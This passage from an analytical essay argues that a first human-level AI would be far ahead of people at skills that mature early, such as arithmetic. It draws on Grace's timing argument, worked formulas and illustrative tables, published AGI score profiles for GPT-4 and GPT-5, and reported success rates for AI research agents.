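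The argument therefore depends on the design, and it fits an unmodified brain emulation best. All of the emulation's computation goes into reproducing neurons, and none of it can be used to multiply numbers directly without changing the brain. Sotala cites a likely minimum of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for running an emulation at human speed. With Carlsmith's 2020 chips, that would cost about $3,800 an hour, which is more than a human costs, even with nothing added. Adding a simulated calculator would cost little more, but it would not improve the emulation's intuitive sense of numbers.

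The argument has some force for a small network that has already used up its capacity. Marek and colleagues found that such a network had to lose some of one language to improve at another, and improving at arithmetic might similarly make it worse at something else. This could easily happen in a machine that costs as much to run as a human brain, because small, heavily trained models are cheap to run.

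A lack of spare capacity would not stop a network that can call ordinary programs from multiplying or storing data exactly, which are the abilities the argument was supposed to rule out. The argument partly holds only for noticing things unprompted, because the machine still needs enough capacity to know what to look for.

A tight computing budget could still weaken the machine's unaided arithmetic. If a full network has to lose something, arithmetic is a sensible choice, because a calculator can replace it using about a millionth of the budget, while good judgement has no substitute that small. The machine might then be worse than the accountant at multiplying without tools, but with a calculator always connected, it could still do the client's sums much faster and just as accurately.

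## Why skills that improve at different speeds lead to superhuman ones

A designer can make a machine better than people at arithmetic by adding a calculator. Machines may also become better than people at many skills without anyone aiming for it, because the skills reach human level at different times. Grace argued in 2015 that if an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, it will be far past human level at many of them by the time it gains the last human skill. For example, she wrote that a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic.

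Under the at-least reading of "human-level", a machine qualifies only when its weakest skill is good enough, and its other skills keep improving in the meantime. Suppose an AI accountant can add up invoices as well as a person, but needs another ten years before it can remember a client from one visit to the next. By then its developers will have had ten more years to improve its adding.

### How large the leads would be

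Let sᵢ(t) be the system's level on skill *i* at time *t*, and let tᵢ be the time when that skill reaches human level. With *n* skills, the system as a whole reaches human level at the latest of these times,

T = max(t₁, …, tₙ),

and its lead on skill *i* is the progress it made on that skill between tᵢ and T:

Lᵢ = sᵢ(T) − sᵢ(tᵢ).

The last skill to arrive has no lead. Every other skill has one, unless it stopped improving or got worse while the system waited.

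Some skills have a natural measure that can double, such as the number of invoices a system can add up in a row without a slip. If the measure doubles every dᵢ years, the system at time T is better than a person by a factor of

2^((T − tᵢ)/dᵢ).

The dates and doubling times in this table are invented.

| Skill | Reaches human level | Doubles every | Lead if the last skill arrives in 2030 | Lead if it arrives in 2034 |
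|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding invoices without a slip | 2024 | 1 year | 64 times | 1,024 times |
| Finding a document from a description | 2027 | 2 years | 2.8 times | 11 times |
| Remembering clients from year to year | 2030 or 2034 | Not needed | None | None |

If machines take four years longer to match people at remembering clients, their lead at adding will be sixteen times larger by then, although nothing about adding has changed. The leads are therefore largest when one human skill is especially hard for machines.

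They also depend on how finely somebody divides up the mind. Suppose the dates fall at random over twenty years, independently of each other. A skill then waits for the last one for an average of

10 × (n − 1)/(n + 1) years.

That is 5 years for three skills, 8.2 for ten and 9.8 for a hundred. Someone who requires a machine to match people at a hundred narrow skills will wait longer than someone who lists ten broad ones, and will get a more superhuman machine.

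### What could shrink the leads

Grace wrote of skills developing independently, but a general learner may gain many of them together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found that AI systems' abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in their initial training. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) call general progress "a tide that lifts many boats" in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Khoja also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

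Skills that improve together can still reach human level at different times, though, because one can stay well ahead of another. Suppose that every skill depends on a single resource, such as effective compute, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If reliable adding takes 100 units of it and remembering clients takes 10,000, the two skills arrive two years apart. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, they arrive only one year apart, but the lead in adding is just as large, because the first system that can remember clients still has a hundred times as much effective compute as reliable adding required.

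It is uncertain how much better a system would get at addition with a hundred times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think that if effective compute keeps growing exponentially, abilities might grow exponentially, only linearly, or anywhere in between. But a human-level system would still be better than people at the skills it learned first, unless all the skills needed similar amounts of effective compute to reach human level or the extra compute didn't improve them.

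Progress on a skill might also stop near the human level. A model that learns to give tax advice by imitating accountants has no obvious way to become better at it than they are. Genewein and colleagues ask whether AI progress in general will level off near human intelligence, and suggest that systems might overcome a shortage of good human data by training on their own experience, in simulations and in the real world. A system can easily practise arithmetic this way, but it is much harder to practise telling a client tactfully that their business is failing.

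A machine that only imitates people can still become superhuman in breadth, because it imitates many people at once. Khoja and Hiscott note that models trained on the internet have far more knowledge than any person. If a skill levels off just above human level, that limits the machine's lead only in that skill. If it levels off just below, the machine never becomes human-level in the sense of at least matching people at every skill, though its arithmetic can keep improving indefinitely.

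Grace's example also assumes that the first human-level AI will keep the skills of earlier machines. Computers were far better than people at arithmetic by 1950, but language models are a new kind of system and had to learn it again. They matched a careful person with a pencil at unaided arithmetic only around 2025 or 2026, so they have had about a year to build a lead, where Grace might have expected more than seventy. Giving them a calculator makes up most of the difference. But if another design replaces language models shortly before AI matches people at the last remaining skill, its unaided arithmetic may again be poor.

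Designers could also hold a system back on purpose. In the comments on Grace's 2014 reading-group notes, NxGenSentience asked why AI development could not stop at human level, and proposed fixing the first systems' programming in chips that the systems could not rewrite. Another commenter, leplen, replied that people who had worked out how to reach human level would probably know enough to keep going. There might be good safety reasons to limit some skills, but there is less obvious reason to limit arithmetic.

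### What the measured profiles look like

*A Definition of AGI* gives the most complete published profile. It adapts tests of human intelligence to AI and scores ten abilities out of 10 points each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
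| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The abilities improved at different rates. Reasoning gained 7 points in about two years and mathematics gained 6, while storage, retrieval and speed gained nothing. Scores within a single ability are just as uneven. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* converts the parts of GPT-5's working-memory score to a 100-point scale, on which GPT-5 gets 100 for text, 50 for tasks that combine senses, 25 for vision and 0 for sound.

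The widest gap is between mathematics and long-term memory storage. The mathematics tests run from arithmetic to calculus, and GPT-5 got full marks on all five parts. The storage tests require a model to recall details such as the plot of a film from last weekend or an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Both models scored zero on all of them, because neither forms new memories while in use. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and they call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck. If they are right, a model may get little use out of its mathematical lead until somebody fixes its memory, and then benefit from all of it at once.

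Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research to close most of GPT-5's gaps. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8 per cent in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8, against a human average of 88.9. They thought memory storage would need a breakthrough about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028.

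That forecast allows a rough estimate of the lead on mathematics. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a system that arrived at the end of 2028 would come about 3.4 years after mathematics got full marks. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. Over 3.4 years it would fall by a factor of

4^3.4 ≈ 110.

Even if models got no better at mathematics in that time, they would do the same work for less than a hundredth of the price. The last skill would probably arrive somewhat later than the 95-point model, because a model can score 95 with one ability only half complete.

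GPT-5's profile is now well out of date. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general capability, which rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that each 5-point rise roughly doubles the length of the software tasks a model can do with 80 per cent success. By that rule, the increase corresponds to tasks more than five times as long. The project page for *A Definition of AGI* still gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

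Other tests show a similar mixture in slightly newer models. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, a summary of an annual Stanford University report, says that AI reached 93 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions in 2025, against 81.2 per cent for human experts. The best model at reading clocks with hands was right 50.1 per cent of the time, against 90.1 per cent for people. In a test of 53 models in early 2026, 42 advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away, apparently without considering that the car had to get there too.

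### Success by type of research task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's AI agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary a good deal by type of task. OpenAI's introduction gives the rates for three of the types below, and the Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports the other two.

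| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

In broader categories, the agents succeeded at 69 per cent of communication tasks, 58 per cent of analysis tasks and 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

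We can use these figures to estimate how far apart in time two skills might reach human level. The estimate uses odds, the ratio of successes to failures. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent in seven months, so the odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85, a factor of about 2.9. Suppose that agents' odds improve at this pace on every type of task, and that a competent researcher succeeds 90 per cent of the time, which means odds of 9. Agents would then match the researcher at monitoring in about 6 months and at writing code to run models in about 22. In those 22 months, their odds for monitoring would rise from 3.8 to about 100, a success rate of 99 per cent.

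On these assumptions, an agent that had just caught up at writing the code would fail at monitoring about one time in a hundred, compared with one in ten for the researcher. That lead is real but small compared with a computer's lead in arithmetic, as one would expect from a general learner whose skills improve at similar rates. The actual pace may be slower, since OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over.

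Infobae (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. On the competitive reading, a machine with uneven skills can therefore be human-level for a job long before its weakest skill catches up.

Strong skills can also cover for weak ones, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A firm might give an AI accountant a very large context window to make up for its inability to form memories. They warn that this workaround is expensive and fails when a job depends on weeks of accumulated context. But it might work well enough for the firm to hire the AI years before it can form memories, when its lead over people in other skills is smaller.

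### Are these the skills one would expect?

Grace's argument implies that a machine's skills will be uneven, but not which will come first. Predicting the order requires a theory of what is easy for machines. The newsletter Second Thoughts observes that machines long ago passed people at some of the things people do badly. A free chess program can crush Magnus Carlsen, and the newsletter asks whether this is because computers are so good at chess or because even he is bad at it. Moravec's paradox similarly suggests that arithmetic and formal reasoning will come first and perception late.

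GPT-5's high score for mathematics and low score for vision fit this well, as do the clocks, but the results for long-term memory storage fit badly. Part of that test is exact recall, which people do poorly and ordinary computers mastered decades ago. Both models still scored zero, because a neural network does not automatically have the abilities of the computer it runs on.

OpenAI's results only partly fit this pattern. Monitoring a training run means watching numbers for hours, which bores people, and answering technical questions requires wide knowledge. TechRadar reports that the agents are still weak at judgement and at planning experiments. But the agents' weakest skill on the list is writing code to run models, which few people find easy.

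Naam suggests that developers and testers favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is often messier. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from standard tests are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Messy skills may therefore reach human level much later than test results imply. That would give skills like long addition more time to pull ahead, because adding a column of invoices is almost the same task at work as in a test.

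### What a test with a top score leaves out

The ten scores in *A Definition of AGI* can't measure how much better an AI is than a highly proficient, well-educated person, because matching that person earns the maximum of 10 on each.

For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got the full 2 points for arithmetic, where the sample question is to work out how many pens Janet has after buying some more. Yet GPT-4 got nearly all its four-digit multiplications wrong, and the strongest models of late 2026 can multiply 20-digit numbers without a mistake. Both models also got full marks for working memory for text, which the test measures with tasks like reversing a short list of numbers. GPT-5 can take in much longer documents, but this raises only its reading score.

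GPT-5 had already scored 10, the maximum, for mathematics as a whole in 2025. Genewein and colleagues list several later achievements by AI systems, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. A system that can prove such things would score no higher than GPT-5 did.

The skill profile that Burnell and colleagues propose would distinguish an average accountant from an exceptional one, but a machine that beat every adult in the comparison sample would be placed at the top of the scale whether it was twice as fast as the best of them or a billion times as fast. Their plan to use tasks that developers have not seen addresses a different problem, which is that a model trained on the test questions, or on very similar ones, can appear to reach human level before it has.

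To measure how far a machine is ahead of people, a test needs a scale that extends beyond human performance, such as the length of the numbers a system can multiply, the time it takes or the price of each correct answer. It also needs results from ordinary people, which are often missing. The project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* began as an attempt to find how long machines took to go from average human skill to superhuman skill at various tasks. Its author focused instead on the strengths and weaknesses of machines and people, partly because testers had compared some of the programs only with experts. Those comparisons could not show when the programs overtook average players or workers.
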